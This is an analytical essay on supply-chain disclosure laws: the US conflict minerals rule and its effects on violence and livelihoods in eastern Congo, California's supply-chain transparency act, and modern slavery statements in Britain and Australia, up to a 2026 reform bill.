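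A boycott followed almost at once. From April 2011, a coalition of electronics companies that included Apple, HP and Dell stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals had not funded the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there. Companies found it easier to buy elsewhere than to document a supply chain through a war zone, because the Congo supplied only a tiny share of the world's tin and tungsten and about 15 percent of its coltan, the ore that contains tantalum.

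Parker and Vadheim explain what happened next with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the "stationary bandit". An armed group that expects to control a mine for years has a reason to tax the miners moderately and keep rivals away, since it earns more if the miners keep digging. When the buyers leave, there is little left to tax, and the group may rob the people it used to tax or fight another group for a mine that is still profitable.

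Gold mines remained profitable. Gold is easy to hide and carry across a border, whereas 3T ore is bulky and comes with waste rock that can help to identify its origin. In addition, most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC's rule does not reach. Satellite images show that deforestation slowed around 3T mines after the law passed but not around gold mines, which fits this account.

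Lost wages probably added to the violence. Bloem suggests that unemployed miners had less to lose by joining an armed group. A researcher who studied the ban described an increase in thefts, robberies and armed attacks as the local economy worsened.

### Start dates and unreliable data

The choice of start date probably explains much of the disagreement with Baik and colleagues. Suppose a hypothetical territory saw violence in 10 percent of months before 2010, 20 percent from 2010 through 2013, and 15 percent afterwards. A researcher who uses 2010 as the start date would find that violence rose. One who uses 2014, and has no data from before 2010, would find that it fell by a quarter.

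Rockmore and colleagues argue that Baik and colleagues in effect compared two periods that both came after the law had begun to change behaviour. The SEC's staff replied to GAO that reports could hardly have had effects before companies filed them. On that view, the law Congress passed, not the SEC's rule, caused any changes between 2010 and 2014.

Measuring from 2014 comes closer to isolating the effect of the reports, but the starting period included the boycott and a major rebellion, so a later improvement may be partly a recovery. Measuring from 2010 captures everything the law set off, including buyers' hasty departure. Lawmakers deciding whether to pass a similar law need this broader measure, because companies will respond to the announcement as well as to the reporting requirement.

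An early start date also brings in events that the law may not have caused. The SEC's staff listed several, including Kabila's ban and a rebellion in 2012 and 2013 by the armed group M23. GAO treated the ban as part of the response to the law, which is plausible given the timing but hard to prove. The rebellion is harder to link to the law. It could explain some of the extra violence across the 27 territories, but it could explain the gold result only if the fighting was concentrated where there were many gold mines. The SEC's staff placed the fighting mostly around the city of Goma.

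Better reporting can look like more violence in the conflict data. In 2017 several organisations launched the Kivu Security Tracker, which mapped violence in eastern Congo. The tracker was ACLED's only source for 6 percent of the violent events it recorded there in 2017 and 38 percent in 2018. This is a particular concern because the strongly affected territories include both Kivu provinces.

GAO therefore repeated its calculation without the events that only the tracker had reported, and the gold result hardly changed. Baik and colleagues' data also include the tracker's first years, which Rockmore and colleagues think inflated the study's measure of violence. But inflated figures for later years would not easily explain the fall in violence around 3T mines.

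Reporting also may not have improved when the law passed. Another researcher compared ACLED's records with what villagers in eastern Congo remembered. The two matched closely for 2008 and 2009, but ACLED missed some of the conflicts that villagers recalled from 2010 and 2011. If anything, these gaps would hide an increase in violence in the first two years.

Counts of mines are also uncertain, because violence affects where survey teams can go. A territory may appear to have few mines because it was too dangerous to visit, or appear to gain mines when it becomes safer. To check whether this affected its results, GAO repeated the analysis using only mines that the teams had visited before 2011. The gold result still held, and the estimated effect of each mine was larger, perhaps partly because each mine counts for more in a shorter list.

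### What happened to miners' families

Up to 16 percent of the Congo's population depends on small-scale mining, so the loss of buyers affected far more people than the miners. Stoop and colleagues report that researchers generally agree the slowdown immediately harmed living conditions in mining communities. Some Chinese buyers stayed but paid much less than before.

Parker, Foltz and Elsea found in 2016 that the boycott had raised infant mortality, according to *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* (2025). A family that loses its mining income has less to spend on food and medicine, and violence may make it harder to reach a clinic. This is perhaps the most serious criticism of the law, because the harm fell on people Congress meant to protect.

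Certification did not help everyone who stayed in mining. Good Authority's *In eastern Congo, economic colonialism in the guise of ethical consumption*, which draws on fieldwork in 2013 and 2014, described one tagging scheme and its partner projects as the only legal route to international markets for "conflict-free" minerals. Mines outside the scheme had to sell illegally or close. In 2024, Foreign Policy's *The Problem With 'Conflict-Free' Minerals* reported that such schemes were still failing to improve small-scale miners' lives.

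Not everyone accepts this account of the damage. The SEC's staff pointed to a 2018 article by Koch and Kinsbergen, who examined whether earlier research had exaggerated the law's unintended effects. GAO gave the article little weight because Koch and Kinsbergen analysed competing narratives about the boycott and did not statistically test the law's effects.

### What defenders say

Supporters of the rule can fairly say that nobody should have expected it to end a conflict with so many causes. Experts told GAO that ethnic tension, land disputes, corruption and interference by neighbouring countries all contribute to the violence. State Department officials thought M23 would fail without Rwanda's support. Armed groups also raise money from sources other than minerals. UN experts reported in 2022 that M23 was collecting an average of $27,000 a month from people who carried goods on foot through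 one border crossing into Uganda.

This would explain why violence did not fall, but not why it spread around gold mines. Accepting it also means accepting part of the critics' case. In 2014, about 70 academics and other experts signed an open letter arguing that campaigners had misunderstood the relationship between minerals and conflict. *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo*, a 2025 opinion piece in RealClearWorld, similarly argued that advocates had blamed a complicated war on a single cause and then offered a single solution.

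The better defence is that responsible sourcing programmes grew and armed groups became less present at the mines they reached. In 2017 the State Department reported that tracing schemes resulting from the rule had led to reforms that reduced armed groups' presence around 3T mines, though not gold mines. The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines between January 2021 and April 2023 and found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35 percent of 3T sites and 55 percent of gold sites. Defenders would predict this gap, but gold was always harder to police, and some 3T sites became safer because industrial companies took over and guarded them.

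Life near the mines may have improved less than these figures suggest. A 2020 study compared households in areas with and without tracing schemes. Households in areas with schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits from state mining officials, but they did not report feeling more secure.

Chang and Christensen (2024), in *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?*, tested certification at small gold mines, where it was most needed. They estimate that the law's passage did not significantly change patterns of conflict, contrary to the studies that found a rise from 2010. But after auditors visited a mine, conflicts started by armed groups moved from within 10 kilometres of it to between 25 and 75 kilometres away. The total within 75 kilometres hardly changed, so any gain in safety near an audited mine meant more danger for people farther away.

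## California's supply chain law and the suppliers who improved

Most companies that file conflict minerals reports cannot tell where their metal came from. California avoided that problem in a law it passed in 2010, the same year as the conflict minerals law. California's law requires large retailers and manufacturers to describe their own efforts against slavery and human trafficking among their suppliers, which they ought to know. A company must state whether it inspects factories, for instance, but not what the inspectors found. The state has little power to punish companies that ignore the law, and most early statements contained almost no detail. Even so, a study in a leading accounting journal found that suppliers' human rights records improved, a more hopeful result than those of most research on eastern Congo.

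### Five topics on a website

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act grew out of a campaign by the actress Julia Ormond. According to Yu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs and Vertical Integration*, the campaign surveyed companies about labour in their supply chains and drew 67,000 emails from consumers but answers from only 58 companies. That imbalance helped bring about the law, which made disclosure compulsory.

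The law took effect in January 2012. According to the California Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it covers any company that calls itself a retailer or manufacturer on its California tax return, does business in the state and has worldwide receipts above $100 million a year. The company must address five topics:

1. **Verification:** whether it assesses the risk of slavery and trafficking in its supply chains, and whether an outsider does the assessing.
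2. **Audits:** whether it audits suppliers against its own standards, and whether the audits are independent and unannounced.
3. **Certification:** whether its direct suppliers certify that their materials comply with local laws on slavery and trafficking.
4. **Accountability:** whether it has procedures for dealing with employees and contractors who break its rules.
5. **Training:** whether it trains the staff who manage its supply chain.

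The company must disclose "to what extent, if any" it does each of these things. A toy company that does none of them can comply by admitting this in five sentences on its website, with a clear link from its home page.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, and the only remedy is an injunction, a court order to comply. A company that ignores the law for years therefore risks little more than being ordered to publish its statement. In 2015 the Attorney General sent companies letters that, according to the National Law Review, generally gave them 30 days to report whether they were complying or why they thought they were exempt. The office also published a guide with model statements. KnowTheChain, a campaign group that scores companies on their efforts against forced labour, welcomed the guide but noted that it came more than three years after the law took effect.

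Companies have more to fear from their customers, because the Act leaves other legal remedies intact. Yu describes two lawsuits. In 2015 a shopper accused Costco of knowing about slave labour in its Thai prawn supply chain and not telling customers. In 2019 another plaintiff sued Nestlé for labelling products "sustainably sourced" when, she alleged, child slaves had harvested the cocoa. A judge refused to dismiss that case in 2022. Defending such a suit takes money and attention even if the company wins. The threat of one may keep companies from lying in their statements, but it may also lead their lawyers to make the statements as vague as possible.

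### What companies wrote

In *Mandated social disclosure*, a 2018 article on the California law, Birkey, Guidry and colleagues examined 105 listed retailers with stores in the state. They searched the companies' websites in the first ten days of January 2012 and found statements on 87 of them. They scored each statement on the five topics, giving one point for a general mention and two for more extensive information, for a maximum of ten.

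The companies that posted statements scored 5.67 on average. A company could score five by writing one vague sentence on each topic, which is roughly what most did. Fifty of the 87 gave no extensive information on any topic, and only four gave it on all five. Thirty companies went into detail about certification, more than for any other topic, perhaps because certification is cheap for them when the supplier does the certifying. Only eight went into detail about audits.

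Forty-three of the 87 retailers with statements lacked the required home page link, so only 44 of the 105 retailers, or 42 percent, had a statement and linked to it as the law requires. This helps explain a harsher finding from 2015, when Development International, a non-profit evaluator, rated the statements of 1,504 companies. Most did not comply, according to CSRwire's *Majority of Companies Not Legally Compliant With California Trafficking/Slavery Disclosure Law* (2015). The group judged compliance on eight criteria and rated companies' anti-slavery conduct separately, according to OSCE's *Corporate Compliance with the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010*. Separate ratings make sense because a company that audits every factory but forgets the link does not comply. *Corporate Compliance with the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (Bayer and Hudson, 2017) later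 reviewed performance in 2016.

Investors seem to have expected the law to hurt retailers. Birkey and colleagues found that retailers' shares did a combined 2.29 percent worse than the market over the three days around the state senate's final vote and the three days around the governor's signature. For a retailer worth $5 billion, that is about $115 million, far more than it costs to write a web page, so investors were probably worried about campaigns, lawsuits or more expensive suppliers. Clothing and footwear retailers, whose supply chains are riskier, trailed the market by 3.22 percent, and the others by 1.44 percent. Other news about retailing could account for part of the loss, but Yu also found a negative reaction on the same dates when comparing companies under the law with companies outside it.

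### What happened to suppliers

The main evidence that the law did some good is Guoman She's *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (*The Accounting Review*, 2022), which uses companies outside the law as a comparison group. A Boston College research brief, *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, seems to describe the same work and gives its scale as 1,500 companies between 2005 and 2016.

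Researchers cannot see companies' tax returns, so they have to guess which companies the law covers. Yu borrowed Guoman She's method, with one change. As Yu describes it, the method counts a manufacturer or retailer with sales of at least $100 million as covered if it meets any of three tests. The company is headquartered or incorporated in California, more than 20 percent of its factories are there according to federal records of toxic emissions, or California makes up more than 20 percent of the mentions of states and countries in the main sections of its 2010 annual report. Yu replaced the last test with the share of the company's subsidiaries in California.

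Companies covered by the law increased their due diligence on suppliers, and suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15 percent as a result, according to *Power to the Stakeholders*, a summary from HKU Business School, Guoman She's university. Suppliers also had fewer recorded violations of labour law. Some companies stopped buying from bad suppliers and others took on better ones. The effects were larger where campaign groups monitored the company, where its institutional investors were more socially minded, where its customers were more socially conscious, and where its suppliers worked in countries with a higher risk of labour abuse.

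### What a better supplier score can mean

The increase in due diligence is less convincing than the supplier results. Researchers usually measure due diligence from what companies publish, and this law required companies to publish it. A retailer that had audited factories for ten years without mentioning it could look as if it had started in 2012. This problem affects the supplier results less, because most suppliers did not have to post a statement.

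But a 15 percent improvement in "human rights performance" is presumably a change in a score, and such scores usually come from rating agencies that rely heavily on companies' own policies and reports, along with news coverage. The California law encourages buyers to demand such policies and reports from suppliers. A supplier that adopts a code of conduct because a customer requires a certificate may get a better score while its workers' hours stay the same. The fall in labour violations is better evidence, since a company cannot lower that number by writing a policy. But a violation is recorded only if an inspector or journalist finds it, and the factories where forced labour is most likely often get the fewest visits.

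An average can also rise without any supplier improving. A clothing company with four suppliers that score 25, 40, 45 and 50 out of 100 has an average of 40. If it replaces the worst with one that scores 49, its average rises to 46, a 15 percent increase, although conditions haven't changed in any of the five factories. The workers at the factory it dropped may be worse off. HKU Business School's summary attributes the improvement partly to companies changing suppliers, so some of the 15 percent probably came from that rather than from suppliers treating people better.

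A related study makes it more plausible that some suppliers did improve. In a 2023 draft of *ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains*, Bisetti, She and Žaldokas found that American companies cut their imports from a supplier by 11.1 percent after it had an environmental or social scandal. Suppliers' scores later rose more when customers had cut imports more. Losing orders may have pushed these suppliers to reform, or at least to look better to raters.

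Other pressures could have affected the same companies. About 230 of the 282 companies that Yu counts as covered have their headquarters in California, so this method largely compares Californian companies with the rest of the country. Congress passed the conflict minerals rule ten weeks before California's governor signed the Act, and that rule most affected electronics companies, many of which are Californian. Campaigners were also focusing more on forced labour. Effects would be larger at companies under pressure from campaigners if the law had caused the change, but also if the campaigners would have caused it without the law.

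There is also an error in the opposite direction. A national chain based in Ohio with a hundred shops in Los Angeles has to comply, but it may well end up in the comparison group, which would make the study understate the effect. It is hard to know which error is larger.

Yu's study helps a little because it measures changes that companies cannot make by rewriting a web page. After the law passed, covered companies were 1.4 percentage points more likely in any year to buy a company at another stage of their supply chain, mostly a stage closer to the raw materials. They also had fewer suppliers and outsourced less production. A company that owns a factory can control conditions there directly instead of relying on a supplier's word. Yu found no change in other kinds of acquisition, which counts against the idea that Californian companies were buying more companies of every kind. The results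 were similar when Yu left out companies with headquarters in California.

The increase of 1.4 percentage points is nearly half the usual rate of 3 percent a year, but among 282 companies it amounts to about four extra buyers a year. A handful of companies with other reasons to buy their suppliers could account for that. It is also unclear whether workers benefited, since Yu measured who owned the production, not how they treated workers.

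### Why this law got further than most

The simplest reason is that the companies already had the information. An executive can find out in an afternoon whether the company audits its suppliers, but tracing tin to a mine may be impossible. This is probably why 83 percent of the retailers had posted a statement within ten days, though most of the statements were thin. The drawback is that readers learn about a company's procedures but not whether its workers are free.

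A later California law, from 2024, requires employers to publish what voluntary audits of their labour practices find about child labour, as Congiu and Gilbert (2025) describe in *Business and Human Rights 2025*. An employer that commissions no audit has nothing to publish, so the law gives managers a reason not to commission one.

Comparing companies is also fairly easy, because they all have to answer the same five questions. A campaigner can check which of ten clothing retailers admit that they warn suppliers before an audit. Guoman She found larger effects where the law had done more to make companies' information comparable. But someone still has to read the statements and rank the companies.

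KnowTheChain does this for some industries. According to Yu, its 2018 ranking gave the electronics company Amphenol 9 points out of 100, and the group argued that Amphenol was complying with neither California's law nor Britain's. Shareholders proposed that the company disclose more, so that investors could judge how well it was dealing with the risk of forced labour. Few shoppers have heard of Amphenol, but its investors could use the ranking to pressure its managers.

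Some evidence suggests that buyers reacted as well. An earlier version of Guoman She's paper reported that companies with more due diligence gained market share and those with less lost it, which did not happen with conflict minerals. The abstract of the published article, on the HKU Business School website, reports the improvement at suppliers instead. The market share result might also have another cause, since a well-run company may both check its suppliers and win customers for unrelated reasons.

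This pressure affects companies unevenly. A clothing brand with a group campaigning against it and a pension fund among its shareholders has good reason to expect that someone will read its statement. A company that makes unbranded parts and has neither can post the same few vague sentences every year, and an injunction from the Attorney General would at worst make it add another.

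## Modern slavery statements in Britain and Australia

Britain adopted California's idea in 2015 and applied it far more widely. California's law covers large retailers and manufacturers, while section 54 of the UK Modern Slavery Act covers large businesses of every kind, including law firms, banks and universities, and requires them to publish a new statement every year. "Modern slavery" is an umbrella term for forced labour, debt bondage, human trafficking and similar abuses. Australia followed in 2018 with a stricter law. Both laws require disclosure, and researchers and campaigners have read thousands of the statements. Most contain little that a reader could use, and in November 2026 the British government announced that it would add a duty to act.

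### What section 54 requires

Britain's Modern Slavery Act requires companies with a worldwide turnover of £36 million or more to publish a statement every year of the steps they have taken to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. A company that has taken no steps can say that instead. The Act's only other strict requirements are formalities. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must put it on its website with a prominent link from the home page.

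The Act also suggests six topics, which Clifford Chance's *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026) sets out:

1. the company's structure, business and supply chains
2. its policies on slavery and trafficking
3. its due diligence
4. where the risks lie and how it manages them
5. how well its efforts are working
6. staff training

The company may cover these topics but does not have to. The furniture retailer could write three sentences about a training course, leave out its suppliers, and still comply.

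The only sanction for a company that fails to publish a statement is an injunction, which the Home Secretary can ask the High Court to grant. The law firm Clifford Chance is not aware that any Home Secretary has ever done so, and Linklaters' *UK Government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties* gives the same answer. The Home Office minister Jess Phillips (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Slavery*, that the department does not routinely review the statements' quality or accuracy, or assess whether companies comply.

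Ministers intended consumers, investors and campaigners, rather than the government, to check companies' statements. According to the Home Office's impact assessment *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), the aim was a "race to the top" in which these groups would press companies to do more. *Organisational responses to mandatory modern slavery disclosure legislation* (Rogerson, Crane and colleagues, 2020) traces this hope to a theory called experimentalist governance, in which the government sets a broad goal and lets companies decide how to meet it. Companies report what they tried, compare themselves with one another and copy what worked best, and the government then revises the goal. The theory depends on companies trying different things and on somebody comparing the results.

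### What the companies published

Many companies did not publish statements at all. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit group that tracks companies' conduct, set up a public registry in 2016 because the government had not created one. Its five-year assessment, *Modern Slavery Act* (2021), draws on more than 16,000 statements and estimates that 40 percent of the companies covered by the Act were not reporting. An earlier independent review for the government put the figure at over a third, according to the Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*. Both figures are estimates because the Act also covers foreign companies that do business in Britain, which are hard to count. Big listed companies were more likely to report. One study found that 43 of the FTSE 350 (the largest companies on the London stock market), or about 12 percent, had published nothing.

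The 40 percent also leaves out companies that published a statement but got the formalities wrong. A company could meet the three formal requirements in an afternoon, with a link, a signature and a line in the board's minutes. The share that met all three rose from 19 percent in 2018 to 30 percent in 2020. If the 30 percent is a share of the companies that published, only about 18 percent of all the companies covered did everything the law required (0.6 × 0.3).

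Researchers have mostly studied the statements through content analysis. The largest systematic academic review, *Mandatory CSR Disclosure*, covers statements that 934 companies published in 2016. That is about one in 24 of the roughly 22,000 organisations that the Home Office now thinks the Act covers, so probably nobody outside the company has read the typical statement carefully.

In 2018 the Resource Centre scored the statements of FTSE 100 companies, which have the most readers, on 54 indicators grouped under the Act's six topics. The average was 31 out of 100, but Marks & Spencer, a clothing and food retailer, scored 78, so a large company could do much better than average. Companies scored lowest on effectiveness, averaging 17 percent. Fewer than half gave any information on which countries, commodities or groups of workers were at risk in their supply chains, and fewer still described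 the risks they had found. About three-quarters said they had a channel for complaints, but none reported receiving a complaint about modern slavery through it.

A hundred of the largest companies in Britain, with suppliers all over the world, probably had some such cases. Workers may not have known about the channels or may have been afraid to use them, or companies may have received complaints and left them out, but a reader cannot tell which.

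A cruder search of the whole registry found the phrase "trade union" in only 792 of the 16,000 statements, about 5 percent, and the word "remedy" in 2,676, about 17 percent. The Resource Centre did not check the context, so some of those may have been passing mentions. It also cites Aramark, a large catering and facilities company. Aramark's statement met all three formal requirements but mostly described, in general terms, its use of an audit platform.

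Smaller and less famous companies did no better. *Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)* (Pinnington, Benstead and Meehan, 2022) assessed the statements of 95 suppliers to the British central government. It used a scoring framework from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, which grades each part of a statement on three levels. Most statements were at or below the first, basic level. The result is discouraging because these companies had a powerful customer that had written the law and was spending £255 billion on suppliers.

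Later assessments were similar. Quinn Emanuel's *Amendments to the Modern Slavery Act 2015* reports that a parliamentary committee found the statements highly variable and inconsistent. In December 2025 the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, whose post the Act created, warned that companies could still comply without taking meaningful action. The Resource Centre concluded in 2021 that most companies had made no significant improvement in policy, practice or performance. However, it could judge performance only from what companies wrote, and it acknowledges that a statement may leave out some of a company's work.

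### How boilerplate arises

Suppose the furniture retailer asks its compliance manager to write its first statement. She has a week and no budget, so she reads the statements of three competitors. Each has a paragraph on the company's zero tolerance of slavery, a list of policies and a sentence about training. She writes something similar, because copying is quick and a company whose statement looks like everyone else's is unlikely to attract attention.

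Rogerson and colleagues found this happening among universities, which the Act covers because the government considers them sufficiently commercial. They interviewed the staff responsible for modern slavery at 33 universities, more than a quarter of those that had to report, and read their statements. The statements gave little detail, hardly varied and had led to little action. Universities had responded as a sector instead of separately, which Rogerson and colleagues call a herding effect. This removes the competition that was supposed to raise standards. They also found that universities were badly equipped to manage their supply chains and their governing bodies paid the subject little attention.

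Universities may be an extreme case, as Rogerson and colleagues acknowledge. Few students choose a university for its procurement policy, while a clothing brand might gain or lose customers over its factories. But most organisations the Act covers are probably more like universities than famous brands in this respect. A company that leases forklift trucks to warehouses, for example, has no reason to compete on its modern slavery statement.

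A lawyer reads the compliance manager's finished draft. Suppose it mentions that recruiters charged workers illegal fees at two of the retailer's Malaysian suppliers. The lawyer will probably ask how a journalist or claimant might use that sentence, and suggest replacing it with one about the company's commitment to ethical recruitment. In its official guidance, *Transparency in supply chains*, the Home Office asks companies to be open about the cases they find so that others can learn from them. But a company that follows this advice takes a risk that less open competitors avoid, and no one rewards it.

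*The Organizational Dynamics of Compliance With the UK Modern Slavery Act* (Monciardini, Bernaz and Andhov, 2019) explains how this way of thinking takes hold. It draws on the statements of ten FTSE 100 food and tobacco companies and on interviews with people in business, civil society and public office. It uses a theory that the sociologist Lauren Edelman developed from American laws against discrimination at work. In this theory, managers learn what a vague law means from compliance staff, lawyers and consultants, who tend to describe it as a risk to the company. The company then adopts policies, offices and complaint procedures that look like compliance. Some of these work, but many are symbolic and change little. Over time, people start to treat having the policy as obeying the law.

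In Edelman's theory, courts eventually accept symbols of compliance too, so a company can use its policy as a defence when a victim sues. Monciardini and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether this would happen with modern slavery. Their study also covered only ten large companies in two industries, which is a small base for a general theory. But the theory fits what other researchers found, and it explains why statements can become longer and more polished while the companies change very little.

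Companies write more about their own offices than about their suppliers, partly because staff training is cheap, entirely under their control and easy to count. A retailer can truthfully report that 94 percent of its staff completed an online course, but readers learn nothing from this about the sawmill that supplies its timber. Audits and certificates deal more directly with suppliers, and companies relied on them heavily in the early statements. But a factory manager who knows when the auditor is coming can hide a good deal, and researchers have found social audits poor at detecting forced labour.

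The format also lets companies leave out their own part in the problem. A buyer that demands lower prices every year and doubles an order at short notice makes it more likely that a factory will use forced overtime or unregistered labour. The Home Office's guidance recognises that such practices create risk. The Resource Centre read the statements and found no sign that companies considered their own purchasing when they assessed risks. Low wages and the suppression of unions also make workers more vulnerable, but a company need not mention them, because they are not themselves slavery.

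Pinnington and colleagues think the larger problem is that companies don't know what happens at their suppliers, though the evidence above suggests that companies also publish less than they know. They distinguish the cost of discovery, which is the money and effort needed to find out what happens at suppliers, from the risk of disclosure, which is the harm that publishing it could do to the company. In their analysis of the 95 government suppliers, discovery was the bigger obstacle. The furniture retailer may know its 60 direct suppliers but not the firms that sell them timber and foam, and anyone using forced labour will try to hide it from both the retailer and its suppliers.

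It is plausible that companies disclose little because they have not investigated their supply chains, rather than because they are hiding what they found. This is hard to prove from their statements, since a company that never investigated can publish the same text as one that did and kept quiet. The distinction matters for the design of a law because forcing companies to publish what they know only helps if they know something. Otherwise, a stricter reporting rule will mainly produce better-written statements that contain no more information, unless it also makes investigating worthwhile.

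Pinnington and colleagues suggest that companies disclose what they do not know, which would cost very little. If the retailer stated that it had traced the timber in only 30 percent of its tables, customers and campaigners would know where to ask questions and could check the next year whether the figure had risen. Companies that file conflict minerals reports do something similar when they say they could not determine a metal's origin, but they rarely say how much of the metal this applies to.

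### Australia's required topics

Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 corrected two faults in the British law by making the topics of a statement compulsory and creating a central register. It covers companies with annual revenue of at least A$100 million, a higher threshold than Britain's, and also the federal government. A company must describe its structure, operations and supply chains, the risks of modern slavery in them, what it has done to assess and address those risks, and how it judges whether those actions are working. It must also explain how it consulted the companies it owns or controls. Companies submit their statements to the government, which publishes them on the free, searchable register, so readers don't have to look through thousands of company websites.

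The Act did not include fines. If a company fails to report, the minister can ask for an explanation and publish the company's name.

| | Britain, 2015 Act | Australia, 2018 Act | Britain, 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Businesses with turnover of £36 million or more | Companies with revenue of A$100 million or more, and the federal government | As in 2015, plus public bodies with budgets of £36 million or more |
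| Topics | Six, all optional | Required | Six, required, with reasons for any step not taken |
| Where | Company's website | Government register | Government register |
| Sanction | Injunction, apparently never used | Minister can name the company | Fine of up to £1 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |

The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal charity, worked with academics and other campaign groups to evaluate 102 statements from the first reporting period in *Paper Promises?* (2022). They chose companies that bought goods with well-known risks: clothing from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand, and fruit and vegetables from Australian farms. Of these companies, 77 percent did not cover all the compulsory topics, 52 percent did not identify obvious risks in their supply chains, and only 27 percent appeared to be taking effective action.

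The follow-up, *Broken Promises*, came out later the same year and examined second-round statements from 92 companies. Every measure had improved somewhat. The share of companies that failed to cover all the topics fell to 66 percent, and the share that missed obvious risks fell to 43 percent. A third now appeared to be taking effective action. But more than half of the promises companies had made in their first statements remained unfulfilled. Part of the improvement could come from the slightly different set of companies. Second reports are also normally better than first ones, because companies already have a template.

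Both evaluations also inferred what companies did from what they wrote, so the evidence that reporting improved is fairly good, but the evidence that conduct improved is much weaker.

Required topics seem to have helped most by making gaps visible. In Britain the law allows a company to say nothing about risk, so a campaigner can only call the omission disappointing, whereas in Australia the omission breaks the law, and anyone can find the company's statement on the register and point this out. But the law cannot easily require a good answer, and companies that would have said nothing may just write boilerplate instead. Pinnington and colleagues observe that the Australian Act names the topics but leaves the rest of the content to the company. A glove importer can therefore satisfy the requirement to describe its risks by writing that it "recognises that risks may exist in certain high-risk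 countries and sectors".

Research on other kinds of reporting suggests the same limit. Pinnington and colleagues describe a comparison of French and Canadian companies in which the stricter French law made companies more likely to treat reporting as binding, but their reports still lacked substance. In another comparison, British companies reported better on the environment than Spanish ones, despite Spain's stricter law, because British companies regarded their guidelines as more legitimate. Companies may write useful reports when they consider the questions reasonable and see their peers answering them properly. Legislators can prescribe a report's headings more easily than they can create those conditions.

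In 2023 the statutory review of the first three years of Australia's Modern Slavery Act, led by the former Commonwealth Ombudsman John McMillan, found no hard evidence that the Act had yet caused meaningful change for people living in modern slavery. The review made 30 recommendations, including penalties for companies that fail to report, a lower revenue threshold of A$50 million, and a requirement to have a due diligence system and not just describe one. Parliament created the post of Anti-Slavery Commissioner in 2024, and that December the government accepted 25 of the recommendations in full, in part or in principle. Agreement in principle commits a government to very little, so the Act's critics have given more weight to the review's finding about its effects than to the government's response.

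### The case for the statements

The strongest evidence in the laws' favour suggests that they drew companies' attention to modern slavery. Mike Barry, who ran sustainability at Marks & Spencer, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had prompted the company to look further into its business, where it found things it needed to do better, and had "driven consistency in the marketplace". Phillips said in 2025 that section 54 had made company boards more aware of modern slavery. Even the Resource Centre, which thinks the law failed, accepts that the law raised awareness and encouraged a group of leading companies and investors to do more.

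This evidence is testimony rather than measurement, and much of it comes from people with a reason to be positive. Marks & Spencer also scored 78 when the average was 31, so it is a poor guide to what the Act did for other companies. Still, the claim is believable on a small scale. A director who has to sign a statement every year will sometimes ask what is in it. If that leads even a few hundred companies to check their labour agencies for the first time, some workers will be better off, though content analysis would miss most of these effects.

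The statements have also given campaigners a public record. The Resource Centre could count non-reporters, rank the FTSE 100 and name companies with empty statements only because the law made companies publish. If a company promised in 2019 to map its suppliers by 2021, readers can use that promise as evidence against it, as *Broken Promises* did. But for years the British record depended on a non-profit group to collect the statements, which would otherwise have been scattered across thousands of web pages.

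Finally, defenders describe disclosure as a first step that makes stronger laws possible. The Resource Centre criticizes the Act but still calls it an important experiment whose lessons helped governments and businesses think about stricter rules. Companies that have spent years reporting may also support a duty to act, since it would bind competitors that do less. The British government now gives this as a reason for reform.

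Ministers may instead settle for a reporting law, which costs the government little and looks like action, and put off anything more demanding. Pinnington and colleagues call this a "transparency trap", a term from earlier research. British history supports both readings. The government consulted on strengthening section 54 in 2019 and, in January 2021, again promised fines for companies that fail to publish, but it did not introduce a bill until June 2026, eleven years after the reporting requirement became law.

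Outside pressure probably explains part of what followed. Other rich countries had passed due diligence laws and import bans, and British MPs feared that goods refused elsewhere would be sold in Britain. A representative of the clothing company Shein repeatedly declined to tell a Commons committee whether its products contained Chinese cotton. The American government cited Britain's weak safeguards when it justified new tariffs, according to UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). Ten years of statements with little detail helped reformers show that the law was inadequate, but tariffs may have done more to persuade ministers to act.

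Some critics compare the statements with stronger laws. The Resource Centre points to the US ban on importing goods made with forced labour, after which suppliers quickly repaid workers millions of dollars in recruitment fees. Pinnington and colleagues cite research finding that Britain's Bribery Act, which can make companies criminally liable, changed company policies and practices, and that these changes spread to suppliers. Both comparisons favour enforcement, but they are not quite fair. Customs officers can stop a shipment of gloves from a named factory, and a bribe usually leaves a payment to trace, but a British insurer's supply chain may contain forced labour where nobody has thought to look.

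### Where Britain stands at the end of 2026

The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which the government introduced on 30 June 2026, would rewrite section 54, bringing Britain close to the Australian model and adding penalties that Australia's 2018 Act lacked. The six suggested topics would become compulsory, and a company that has taken no steps on one of them would have to explain why. Public bodies with budgets of £36 million or more would also have to report. Statements would go on a central government site within six months of the end of the financial year, and whoever signs one would have to declare that it is accurate as far as they know.

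The maximum fine is £1 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company at the £36 million threshold could be fined nearly 3 percent of its turnover. Fines that large should reduce the number of companies that publish nothing. But the government would impose them for breaking the reporting rules, such as by missing a topic or a deadline. A company that truthfully admits it has never checked its suppliers, and gives a reason, would still comply. The accuracy declaration may lead some directors to ask harder questions before they sign, and others to sign only statements too general to be wrong.

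The Home Office appears to expect little extra investigation. Its impact assessment puts the direct cost to business of the entire bill, including parts unrelated to slavery, at about £0.2 million a year, or roughly £9 for each of 22,000 organisations. This may cover the time it takes to upload a statement, but not a phone call through an interpreter to a factory in Vietnam. If Pinnington and colleagues are right that discovery is the main obstacle, the bill as costed would not reduce it.

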